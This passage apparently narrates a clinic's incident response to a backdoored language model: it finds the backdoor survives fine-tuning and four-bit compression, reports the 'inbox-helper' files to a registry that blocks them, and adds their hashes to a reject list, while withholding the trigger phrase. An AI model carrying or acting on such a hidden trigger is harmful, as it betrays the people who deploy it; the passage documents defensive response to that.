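The second clinic's extra training weakened the backdoor but left it dangerous. Replacing that model takes an afternoon. The laptops take longer because two of them are with staff on leave. Nobody can confirm the change on those two until they return on 28 September, so the clinic's record for the four-bit copy stays open until then.

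The person who uploaded inbox-helper doesn't answer. After three days the clinic writes to the registry with the file's hash, the weight comparison and the test results, but not the phrase. The registry blocks the files and adds a link to the maintainer's advisory on the model's page. The model had 140 downloads, of which some may be automatic and several may come from the same person. The registry can identify only the 31 made by logged-in users, and it writes to those accounts.

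The clinic sends the maintainer these results for the update on 21 September. They show that the backdoor can survive fine-tuning and compression, but they don't count as the independent confirmation the maintainer is waiting for, because all three models descend from the same training run. Finally, the clinic adds the hashes of inbox-helper and the other two models to its list of rejected files, so that its servers won't load them.
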